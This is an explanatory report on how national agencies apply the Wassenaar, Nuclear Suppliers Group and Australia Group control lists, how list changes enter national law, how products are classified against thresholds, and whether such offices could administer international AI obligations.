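# How national licensing agencies apply multilateral export control lists, and whether they could administer AI obligations

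## The three regimes and the offices that carry them out

Export controls are laws that require a company, university or private person to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as corrosion-resistant pumps, precise machine tools and fast computer chips. A government that controls exports keeps a control list of the items that need a license and assigns an office to decide applications. The officials who examine the applications are called licensing officers.

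An export control in one country achieves little if the buyer can order the same item from a neighboring country, so since the 1970s the main supplier states have met in informal groups, or regimes, to agree on what their control lists should contain. Three of these regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. A fourth, the Missile Technology Control Regime, dates from 1987 and covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related dual-use items.

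The same offices have recently begun to deal with artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the United States has required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI also has to specify which officials in each country would carry it out. An office that already reads technical specifications, vets foreign buyers and refuses sales is an obvious candidate. Its suitability depends on what its officers do now and how much the regimes require of them.

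### What each regime covers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of the three regimes. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a state could put nuclear technology obtained for peaceful purposes to another use. According to Reitmann (2025), *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, seven major suppliers then met in London to strengthen the system built on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was only a few years old. They first met in 1975. Participants now apply two sets of guidelines. One governs specifically nuclear exports, such as reactors, and includes a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for international safeguards, meaning inspection, in the receiving country. The other governs dual-use equipment that ordinary industry also buys. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page lists 48 governments, more than any other regime.

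The Australia Group was formed in response to the use of chemical weapons. In early 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used them in its war with Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with controls on the chemicals concerned. According to the Australia Group's *History*, these controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get around them, so Australia proposed a meeting to align them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group added biological weapons in the early 1990s and now keeps five lists, which cover chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). After its June 2026 plenary, the group reported that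 its members were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group 2026). Australia is the permanent chair, and its foreign ministry houses the secretariat.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods that could improve a country's military capabilities. Governments agreed to set it up in December 1995 in the Dutch town of Wassenaar, and it began work in 1996 with 33 states and a small secretariat in Vienna. According to the secretariat, the Arrangement has a Munitions List of 22 categories and a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace and propulsion. Electronics and computers each have a category, so the dual-use list is the one that bears most directly on AI hardware. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states.

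### Consensus on the list, discretion on the license

None of the three regimes is based on a treaty. Officials of the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore avoid the word "member" and speak of participating governments. The Australia Group's secretariat describes the group as an informal arrangement "with no legally binding obligations for participants". Wassenaar decisions are "politically binding", so in practice a state that ignores one breaks a promise to its partners but does not break any law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, points out in *Wassenaar Arrangement* that the regime has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

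One binding duty under international law in this area comes from United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all countries to combat the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. The resolution does not cover goods whose military use is purely conventional, which make up much of the Wassenaar list.

States in a regime decide by consensus, so they can add or change a list entry or admit another participant only if no state objects. In the Australia Group, licensing and policy officials settle most list changes at the Implementation Meeting. The group has occasionally changed its lists between meetings by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has reached agreement on its lists more consistently than the other regimes. It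 is also the only one without Russia, which has used its veto in other regimes to block new entries, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in June 2026.

Each state alone decides whether to approve or refuse an export, a rule called national discretion, so that veto does not extend to shipments. The Wassenaar secretariat calls the decision the "sole responsibility" of each state, and the chair of the Australia Group wrote in June 2026 that participants "determine proliferation risks for themselves". Two governments can therefore apply the same list entry to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions without breaking the rules, as long as the government that approves has consulted the one that refused where the regime asks for it.

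Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), worked quite differently. It was set up in 1949 to limit military-related exports to the Communist states, and by the time it closed in March 1994 it had 17 members, all industrial countries. COCOM had no treaty either, but its members dealt with actual exports. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes meetings in Paris where members agreed on the technical specifications of items under consideration for sale to Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China, and a secretariat that ruled on exceptions to the agreed restrictions. Because COCOM worked by consensus, any member could veto another's export of a controlled item, and the United States was the most likely to do so. A French manufacturer, for example, could lose the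 sale of a listed machine tool to a Soviet customer because Washington objected.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, COCOM's members agreed in November 1993 to disband it, and in January 1994 they moved to controls at national discretion. Grimmett reports that no participant in the talks on a successor appeared to favor controls as strong as COCOM's, or the American dominance that had come with them. The United States wanted the new regime, Wassenaar, to target Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea by name. Most of the others preferred a general aim of security and stability, with each government choosing its own targets. Under its founding text, Wassenaar is not directed against any state or group of states. The United States also held up Russia's entry until June 1995, when Russia promised to sign no new weapons contracts with Iran.

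Under COCOM, a single state could block another country's sale. The three current regimes still decide by consensus, but a single state can now block only a change to the wording of a list. An AI agreement that required governments to approve individual exports or projects jointly would therefore have a precedent in COCOM, but not in the current regimes.

### Who is inside and who is not

The table covers twelve places as of late 2026. Its Australia Group entries are based on the group's own pages and the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, because the membership table in the secretariat's account leaves out South Korea and Argentina.

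| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No |
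| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the other regimes in the same decade. SIPRI says those applications failed because members remained concerned about Chinese proliferation, after which China's interest declined. India, by contrast, joined Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018 but remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India has not been admitted because it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

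The jurisdictions at the bottom of the table are the important ones for AI chips. Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the world's leading AI chips, belongs to no regime, and most participating governments do not recognize it as a state. Malaysia packages and tests chips and hosts a growing number of data centers. Companies invoice and route chips through Singapore, a trading hub, and the United Arab Emirates is a large buyer and re-export center. The countries that belong to all three regimes hold other parts of the supply chain. American firms design most of the chips, Dutch and Japanese firms build the machines that make them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory.

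Some places outside the regimes also control exports. Singapore and Taiwan run their own licensing systems, and SIPRI describes the regimes' lists as the main reference point for many non-members too. The Australia Group also accepts declarations of adherence from non-members, who promise to follow its guidelines and lists without joining. Albania and Montenegro made such declarations in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan's in 2015. But a government that copies a list has no vote on later versions, and it usually does not see the reports of refusals that participants send one another.

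### Where the licensing office sits

National offices, not the regimes, issue export licenses and apply what regime participants agree. Governments have put these offices in different places. *The national implementation of export controls*, a chapter of an online course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, mentions foreign, defense and economy ministries as well as authorities that belong to no ministry. Some countries have several offices. Belgium has a single seat at the Wassenaar Arrangement in Vienna, but the Arrangement's *National Contacts* page lists separate licensing units for Brussels, Wallonia and Flanders.

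In the United States and Japan, trade ministries license dual-use exports. The US licensing agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, while the State Department licenses arms. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues the licenses. Officers in a trade ministry are close to industry and can learn from it what a product does and who normally buys it. They also work beside colleagues whose job is to help companies sell abroad. This arrangement favors technical knowledge and smooth trade, and it leaves other departments to argue for refusing licenses. The US Defense Department, for example, has its own technology security office.

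Britain's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) brings together officials from the business, foreign and defense ministries. The unit has to settle any diplomatic or military objections before it answers the exporter. This favors decisions that all three ministries can defend, but probably slows the process when they disagree.

Germany has a separate office, the Federal Office of Economics and Export Control (BAFA), which answers to the economics ministry. A specialist office can build a permanent technical staff and treat large numbers of similar applications consistently. It is less suited to cases that depend on relations with a foreign government, and BAFA refers politically sensitive exports to ministries.

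In Singapore, the customs service issues the permits, and Portugal's Tax and Customs Authority does the same for dual-use goods. An agency that handles both the permit and the cargo declaration can compare them and hold a container that does not match, so this arrangement favors control at the border. It is weaker for exports that are not shipped as cargo. The Consortium warns that physical checks will not be enough as more technology crosses borders in intangible form, such as technical data in an email. A trained AI model can leave a country in the same way.

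The ministry that houses a country's licensing office is a poor guide to how strictly the country controls exports. COCOM's decisions also depended on its members' laws and bureaucracies, which Grimmett found varied considerably. The United States pressed hardest for limits, even though a trade ministry administered its dual-use controls. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with making exporting easier. Many governments also have committees in which defense, foreign and economic officials advise on applications or assess them jointly, and a committee's power to stop a license may matter as much as which ministry houses the licensing office.

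Wherever the office sits, the work follows much the same order. The government first writes the agreed list into national law. Someone, usually the exporter at first, then works out which entry, if any, describes the product, which officials call classification. If an entry fits, the exporter applies for a license, and a licensing officer examines the item, the buyer and the stated use. An unlisted item can also need a license, under a catch-all control, when there is reason to suspect a weapons or military use. To keep its decisions in line with those of other governments, the office must send them denial notices when it refuses an export and, where a no-undercut rule applies, consult before it approves an export that another state has refused. After the goods have left, officials may run an end-use check to confirm who has them and for what purpose.

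## Writing an agreed list into national law

A regime's list binds exporters only once a government has put it into national law. How long that takes depends largely on how the law refers to the list. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) describes two extremes. Israel does not take part in the Arrangement, but its export control law referred to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new entries took effect there at once. The law in South Africa, a participating state, referred to the 2010 edition, which exporters there were still using in late 2013. Most large supplier states fall between these extremes. Their officials rewrite the national list about once a year, and a new entry usually takes eight to thirteen months to reach exporters.

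### From a proposal to a binding rule

A change to the Wassenaar list starts as a technical proposal from a participating government. The Experts Group, under a Dutch chair since January 2025, works on the wording during the year, and a General Working Group handles policy questions. The plenary meets once a year, normally in December, and adopts the proposals that no state has blocked. A proposal that fails at one plenary cannot be adopted until the next one, a year later. The experts also stay in informal contact with their counterparts in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, since similar equipment can appear on more than one list. The negotiations are confidential, so a company usually learns of a proposed entry only if its own government asks it for advice.

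One entry from 2024 shows the usual course. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), the plenary of December 4 and 5 adopted a control on technology for producing certain metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing. The European Commission then had to incorporate this entry and the year's other changes into the EU list. It sent its documents to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, on June 5, 2025, and consulted a coordination group of national officials a week later. It adopted the new list on September 8. Parliament and Council had two months to object, and the list appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 14. Starting on November 15, 345 days after the plenary closed, a German company needed a license to send the powder technology to a customer in Brazil.

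Drafting takes up little of that time. A first working paper on the following year's list was ready for a Council meeting on January 27, less than eight weeks after the December 2025 plenary, and a revised one followed in April, according to the register of documents in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission did not adopt the list until September.

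### Four legal routes

In the United States, BIS amends the Commerce Control List, the part of its export regulations that names controlled dual-use items, by publishing a rule in the Federal Register. BIS can issue a binding rule without first proposing it and taking public comments, because export control rules are exempt from that usual requirement. It can also adopt the urgent changes from a given year before the rest. In August 2022 it published controls on four technologies that Wassenaar had agreed to control the previous December, including design software for an advanced type of transistor, and left the other changes for later.

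The EU updates its control list through delegated acts, which are regulations that the Commission adopts by itself under a power granted by Parliament and Council. Each act replaces the whole of Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) fills 251 pages of the Official Journal and applies directly in all 27 member states, so every licensing office changes lists on the same day. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates of six such updates between 2021 and 2025. The updates took 63 to 91 days to go from adoption to publication, a period in which Parliament and Council may object.

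Because the regulation is law in every official language, a translation error can change what a company may export. The European Commission later had to correct eight language versions of the list. The Swedish text of the 2025 update had named the wrong type of filter in an entry on chipmaking equipment, so until the correction, exporters in Sweden and Denmark were reading substantively different rules.

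Ministers amend Britain's list by laying regulations before Parliament. Britain still uses a 2009 EU regulation that it inherited on leaving the Union, although the EU has since repealed it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave exporters advance warning of the 2025 changes on October 23. An updated version of the notice, included in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), gives November 3 as the date the regulations were laid and December 1 as the date they were due to come into force, so the parliamentary stage takes about four weeks. Northern Ireland remains under the EU's dual-use rules, so a company in Belfast had to apply the EU's new list eleven days before a competitor in Manchester was due to apply the British one.

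Japan splits its control list between a cabinet order, which names the controlled goods in general terms, and an ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which sets the technical values. The ministry can change those values without going back to the cabinet. On November 11, 2025, the ministry published a cabinet decision revising the list of goods (University of Liège, 2025). If that revision adopted the Wassenaar changes of December 2024, as the timing suggests, Japan took 341 days to reach the decision and needed further time to bring it into force.

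| Change agreed at Wassenaar | Jurisdiction | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 changes | EU | April 2012 | About 16 months |
| December 2013, most entries | United States | August 4, 2014 | 8 months |
| December 2013, including intrusion software | EU | December 31, 2014 | Nearly 13 months |
| December 2013, intrusion software | United States | March 7, 2022 | 8 years and 3 months |
| December 2024 | EU | November 15, 2025 | 345 days |
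| December 2024 | Britain | December 16, 2025 | 376 days |
| December 2025 | EU | November 20, 2026 | 351 days |
| December 2025 | Britain | Due December 1, 2026 | 362 days |

Each delay is measured from the last day of the plenary. The British figure for 2024 assumes that no earlier amendment carried any of that year's changes. EU updates have become somewhat quicker and more regular since Privacy International complained that they could not keep up with the regimes. The remaining delay of about a year seems to come from consultation and parliamentary scrutiny, and it adds to the time the experts needed to agree.

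An internationally agreed threshold for AI hardware would go through the same process. Governments could shorten it by copying the Israeli method and writing a law that refers to whatever version of the agreed list is current. A parliament that did so would accept in advance whatever its diplomats later agreed to, which may be why the larger supplier countries have kept a national step.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

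The longest delay in the table, which had little to do with procedure, followed the Wassenaar plenary's decision in December 2013 to add two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. One entry covered systems that monitor traffic across internet networks, and a group of related entries dealt with "intrusion software". The intended targets were companies that sold spyware to governments. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, welcomed the decision and hoped that licensing officers would give human rights proper weight.

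The list defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or to defeat the device's protective measures. The software also had to extract or alter data, change the normal path of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside, or do both. The list controlled the systems, equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself.

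The problem was the word "technology", which in export control law means the technical information needed to make something. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove the flaw is real. Exploits usually defeat a protective measure and change the path a program follows, so they fit the definition. An explanation of how to write one could then be controlled technology, and researchers regularly send such explanations across borders to the manufacturer that has to repair the flaw.

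The EU adopted the entries unchanged in a delegated act of October 2014, which came into force on December 31. The consultation was among officials and experts, and the new wording drew little public protest at the time. At least one government, Italy's, used the new wording as intended. It licensed the exports of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, and in 2016 withdrew the company's general permission, so Hacking Team had to apply for each sale outside the EU.

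BIS put most of the 2013 changes into force in August 2014 but held back the surveillance entries, which it proposed for public comment on May 20, 2015. The proposal went further than the Wassenaar text required. It would have required a license for exports to every destination except Canada, and BIS would by default have refused licenses for products that contained or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Under the proposal, a security team in California with an Indian and a German member might therefore have needed licenses to discuss a flaw in its own office.

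More than 200 comments arrived in two months, most of them hostile. Google's security staff wrote that the company might have to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses. Security firms objected that they could not wait weeks for a license while an attack was under way. Outside the United States, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its support from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in September 2015 because of the legal complications of Japan's version of the control.

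BIS never finalized the proposal. In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would ask Wassenaar to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The other participants did not agree, and the December 2016 plenary did not resolve the matter. In December 2017 they settled on narrower wording. The control on supporting systems would now apply to those that generate, deliver or exercise "command and control" over intrusion software, instead of any that communicate with it. The participants also exempted telling the responsible people about a vulnerability and exchanging the information needed to deal with a security incident from the technology controls. American security specialists had joined the US delegation for the renegotiation.

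The American rule still took almost four more years. BIS published it on October 21, 2021, with a license exception that lets companies send most of these items to most countries, subject to restrictions on certain governments and destinations. It took effect on March 7, 2022.

Vague wording clearly caused much of the damage. The negotiators seem to have tested the definition against spyware companies' products, which it described well enough, but not against the daily work of people who defend networks. The two groups use many of the same techniques, so a definition based on what the software does could not separate them. The 2017 exemptions depend instead on why somebody is sharing the information. Consulting a company's incident response team for a few hours in 2013 would probably have exposed the problem.

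The wording was only part of the problem. The same text produced a working control in Italy but strong opposition in the United States, because American law attached heavier consequences to it and because BIS asked for public comment. An agency that issued the rule without first proposing it, as BIS normally may, would have found the flaw only after the rule became binding. It is also hard to blame the original definition for the four years the United States took to issue its rule after participants had corrected the wording. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty with wording wherever they defined a dangerous model or tool by what it can do, since people who test AI systems for weaknesses also need to build things that exploit them.

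### Russia's veto and the lists outside the regime

In 2017 the participants could still fix a bad entry by consensus, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they have found it much harder to add entries. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto prevented Wassenaar from agreeing to several additions, and that a growing number of states, and then the EU, adopted controls on items that governments had proposed and discussed there.

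The first of these controls were national. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state keep a national list of items missing from Annex I. According to VATupdate's *The European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023), the Commission's first compilation of these lists contained entries from the Netherlands and Spain on certain chipmaking equipment and on quantum computers and related electronic assemblies. Britain added controls in the same fields in April 2024. In September 2024 BIS added quantum, chipmaking and 3D printing items to the Commerce Control List and waived the license requirement for exporting them to countries that had enacted equivalent controls. The waiver gave other governments a commercial reason to match the American text. New Zealand followed in October 2025 with national controls on materials processing, electronics and computers.

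National lists left gaps within the EU. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that Article 10 allows a member state to require a license for items on another member's list but does not oblige it to. An exporter of cryogenic equipment for quantum computers could therefore need a license in Spain but not in a neighboring member state. In a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission asked for uniform controls in all 27 states and looked for a way to add items that particular regime members had blocked.

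The Commission relied on an existing power in Article 17, which allows it to amend the list in conformity with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. On May 23, 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". All of them except Cyprus belong to it. The memorandum attached to the draft act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), treats these commitments as sufficient legal ground, although the items had "not yet been added" to the regime's list. A stricter reading of Article 17 would let the Commission copy only what a regime has agreed. The Commission's reading requires only that the states making a commitment be members of the regime, so Russia cannot stop them. Neither Parliament nor the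 Council used its right to object.

The resulting act of September 2025 added entries, all numbered in the 500s, for items that no regime had agreed to control. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* lists the fields: quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, advanced materials and coatings, 3D printing and some tools for the life sciences. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites the *Financial Times* as saying that this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. On November 17, 2025, British ministers laid regulations before Parliament that Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) describes as an alignment with international commitments and the recent EU changes.

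On September 14, 2026, the Commission adopted its next update, which included the regimes' 2025 decisions and, as *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026) points out, again added controls of the EU's own. Adding such controls had looked like an emergency measure in 2025 but was now routine. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026), based on the Commission's announcement, reports that the new items include equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing circuits, among them chips with one or more digital processing units. *Check your material master* (AEB, 2026) places the additional circuits under entry 3A501 and the chipmaking equipment under 3B501, both in the EU's own series. The regulation came into force on November 20.

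The EU list includes computing circuits, which brings it closer to the American controls on AI chips. The British notice of October 2026 covers similar changes and separates them by source. One item refers to the 2025 reviews of the regimes. Another refers to chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialized materials, which Britain controls under its "wider international commitments".

The Wassenaar chair's statement of December 2025 reports that participants updated the lists during the year to take account of technological change. They clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new control on quantum computers, chipmaking machines or AI chips, which is compatible with a Russian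 veto. But the year before, participants added two new controls, on the alloy powder technology and on suborbital spacecraft, so Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* overstates when it claims that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022. Participants can still update existing entries and occasionally add new ones, but not in the fields where Western governments most want new controls.

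The Arrangement's next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. No statement on its outcome appears to have been published by December 5.

### Repairing the regime or replacing it

WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarizes an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of what officials call "Wassenaar minus one". In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed getting around Russia's veto by either excluding it from the Arrangement or carrying on without its involvement. Expulsion would require consensus, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. Russia is also unlikely to leave, because membership gives it international status and the power to stop proposals that could harm its interests. A new body without Russia would avoid the veto, but its founders would have to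 persuade the other 41 participants to join, including states such as India, South Africa and Türkiye that have maintained relations with Moscow. The parallel lists have given the United States, Britain and the EU much of what they wanted from a "minus one" without that negotiation.

Supporters see these lists as a repair. Much of the wording comes from proposals that experts had already discussed in Wassenaar, so the national texts are more alike than independently drafted laws would be. The EU entries replaced differing national controls with a single rule for 27 states. Holland High Tech recalls that the Netherlands restricted the exports of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, under American pressure, and argues that a common European control spares individual governments from facing such pressure alone. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the 2025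 step vital for the economic security of European companies. SIPRI adds that nobody seriously tried to dismantle the existing regimes in 2025.

Critics can object that the new entries reach fewer countries. A participant that stayed out of the parallel arrangements has not promised to control the items, and a non-member that copies the Wassenaar list into its law does not pick them up. The regime's reporting of refused exports covers only items on its own lists, so it leaves out a quantum computer that appears only on national ones. The common list could also be defended as neutral because it was adopted by consensus, which is hard to argue for a list drawn up by the United States and its allies. China, which is outside Wassenaar and restricts exports of its own critical minerals, has good reason to see such a list as directed against it.

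How much this matters depends on the product. Few countries make extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, and nearly all of them belong to the group that is matching its controls, so the parallel lists probably work about as well for these machines as a Wassenaar entry would. AI chips are harder to control this way because they are small and pass through many intermediaries, some in countries outside every regime, such as Malaysia and Singapore. If those governments want to control the chips too, they now have to choose whose list to copy.

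## Deciding whether a product is on the list

Exporters classify a product by comparing its technical data with the figures, wording and notes of the closest entry on the list. The answer is often obvious, but classification takes longer when the product is near a threshold or when the entry depends on what the designer intended.

### How an entry is built

Britain and the EU give each entry a code, such as 2B350 for chemical manufacturing equipment, and American codes have the same form. The first digit is the category, here materials processing. The letter shows the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits indicate where the control came from. For example, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) attributes changes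 in entries 1A202 and 6A225 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a change in 2B352 to the Australia Group. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) also prints a letter under each entry that comes from a regime, so companies can look up the original text.

A description follows the code, usually with numerical values. A machine must have every listed characteristic to fall under an entry for machines "having all of the following", but only one if the wording is "any of the following". Words in quotation marks have special definitions. Notes widen the entry or exclude products from it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) control beryllium compounds, but a note exempts emeralds, a beryllium mineral.

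General notes apply to the whole list. In the nuclear list, a second-hand item counts the same as a new one, and a description without figures covers every variety of the item. Under another note, an unlisted product can need a license because it contains a listed component. A production line with a listed furnace, for example, can need a license if the furnace is the "principal element" of the sale and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Governments consider quantity, value and the know-how involved when deciding whether a component is the principal element.

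The phrase "specially designed" is harder to apply than the figures. Both the nuclear list and the Australia Group's equipment list use it for parts and accessories, and neither defines it. An officer deciding whether a power supply is specially designed for a listed furnace must therefore look at how the power supply was developed and what else it fits. BIS adopted its own definition in 2013. Broadly, it covers parts that give a listed product its controlled performance or are for use in such a product, but exempts ordinary screws and bolts, as well as parts equivalent to those in unlisted products already in production. According to the nuclear guidelines, governments are still seeking "a workable definition for component parts".

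### Who classifies first, and who checks

The exporter classifies the product first, because it knows the product and is liable for shipping it without a required license. In the United States, an exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for a formal classification, which the regulations require BIS to issue within 14 days. Officials don't review most products at this stage.

In Britain, officials check the exporter's classification of a product when an application arrives. According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), an application must include technical specifications detailed enough for experts at the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) to determine whether the goods are on a list. A Technical Assessment Unit checks the "rating", the list entry the exporter has chosen, and officials can send the application back for more information. The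 licensing unit consults the foreign and defense ministries only after this check.

ECJU completed 15,010 applications for standard individual licenses in 2025. It refused 501 and told the applicants in 2,865 cases, or 19 percent, that they needed no license. Some of those applicants had probably misread the list. Others may have applied to be safe, or because the office had warned them about a buyer. These figures don't count the opposite and more dangerous mistake, in which a company wrongly concludes that its product is unlisted and ships it without applying.

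For a few products, the list provides that the government decides whether a model is covered. Frequency changers control the speed of electric motors in factories and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The nuclear list covers those that operate at 600 hertz or more and meet other criteria. The same hardware can often run faster if its software allows it, so a note provides that the government will determine whether a particular model meets the criteria, "taking into account hardware and software constraints".

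### A reaction vessel and a steel bar

Suppose a company wants to export a 250-liter glass-lined reaction vessel. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels of more than 100 and less than 20,000 liters if all the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of listed materials. These materials include glass, titanium, tantalum and alloys with more than 40 percent nickel, and they resist the corrosive substances used to make chemical weapons. The company's vessel is therefore on the list, but a glass-lined vessel of exactly 100 liters would not be.

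Volume means total internal volume, so a vessel sold as holding 90 liters in normal use is still on the list if it would hold 105 when full to the brim. A note excludes interchangeable seals, gaskets and screws from the assessment, so fitting an ordinary rubber seal does not take a vessel off the list. Equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing or water purification is exempt, but only if its design also makes it unsuitable for chemical weapons work. Applying that exemption requires an engineer's opinion, while the rest of the entry can be checked by measurement. The Australia Group publishes a handbook to its chemical lists, but the handbook is not an official publication of record, so the list takes precedence if the two differ.

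Maraging steel is a very strong nickel steel used in aircraft parts, rocket motor casings and the rotors of uranium centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls it if it is "capable of" a tensile strength (the pull it withstands before breaking) of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C. *Maraging steels*, a product data sheet from the French steelmaker Aubert & Duval, gives 1,850 MPa for the company's Maraging 250 grade after hardening. A bar of that grade is therefore off the list, though it would need a license if its tensile strength were 100 MPa higher.

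The stronger 300 grade is harder to classify. The Nickel Institute's *18% Nickel Maraging Steel* gives it a proof stress, the load at which it begins to deform permanently, of 260,000 to 300,000 pounds per square inch, or about 1,790 to 2,070 MPa. Its tensile strength is somewhat higher, so steel of this grade can fall on either side of the threshold, and an officer would want test results as well as the grade name.

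Maraging steel leaves the mill fairly soft and gains its strength when heated for several hours. Aubert & Duval's grade, for example, has a strength of only 1,070 MPa before this treatment. Because of the words "capable of", an exporter cannot avoid the control by shipping a stronger grade soft and letting the customer harden it. Under a technical note, the entry applies to steel before or after heat treatment.

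| Product | On the list? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-lined reaction vessel, 100 liters | No | Volume must exceed 100 liters |
| The same, 101 liters | Yes | Between 100 and 20,000 liters |
| The same, 20,000 liters | No | Volume must be below 20,000 liters |
| Glass-lined storage tank, 20,000 liters | Yes | Tanks have no upper limit |
| Maraging steel bar, 1 meter long, 1,850 MPa | No | Strength must reach 1,950 MPa |
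| The same, 1,950 MPa | Yes | Strength reaches 1,950 MPa |
| Maraging steel block, 1,950 MPa, 75 mm in every dimension | No | Pieces this small are exempt |

The steel figures come from the July 2023 text of the nuclear list. Reitmann reports one change to the dual-use list from the 2025 plenary, concerning turboexpanders, a type of cooling equipment. Reitmann also reports that each government chooses whether to apply changes after the yearly notification or wait for the consolidated text that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes every three years. Licensing offices in two countries can therefore assess the same product against different editions of the list.

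### Strengths and weaknesses of numeric thresholds

With a numeric threshold, an exporter in Osaka and an officer in London can reach the same answer and explain it to a court, but only if they measure in the same way. The nuclear list controls lathes that position a cutting tool more accurately than 6 micrometers along any axis, provided they can work on pieces wider than 35 millimeters, and it prescribes the test in detail. The lathe and the measuring equipment must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand, and the equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the expected result. If the national authority agrees, the manufacturer can instead test five machines of a model and use their average, so an individual machine can be more accurate than its official figure.

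Wassenaar has its own entry for machine tools, which uses a newer standard and is based on how consistently the machine returns to the same position. A manufacturer may have to test the same lathe in two ways, so the measurements are repeatable within one list but not always across lists.

Manufacturers can also use a published threshold to design products that avoid the control. In October 2022, US rules began to cover fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The American chip designer Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal, and the A800 kept most of the A100's usefulness for AI.

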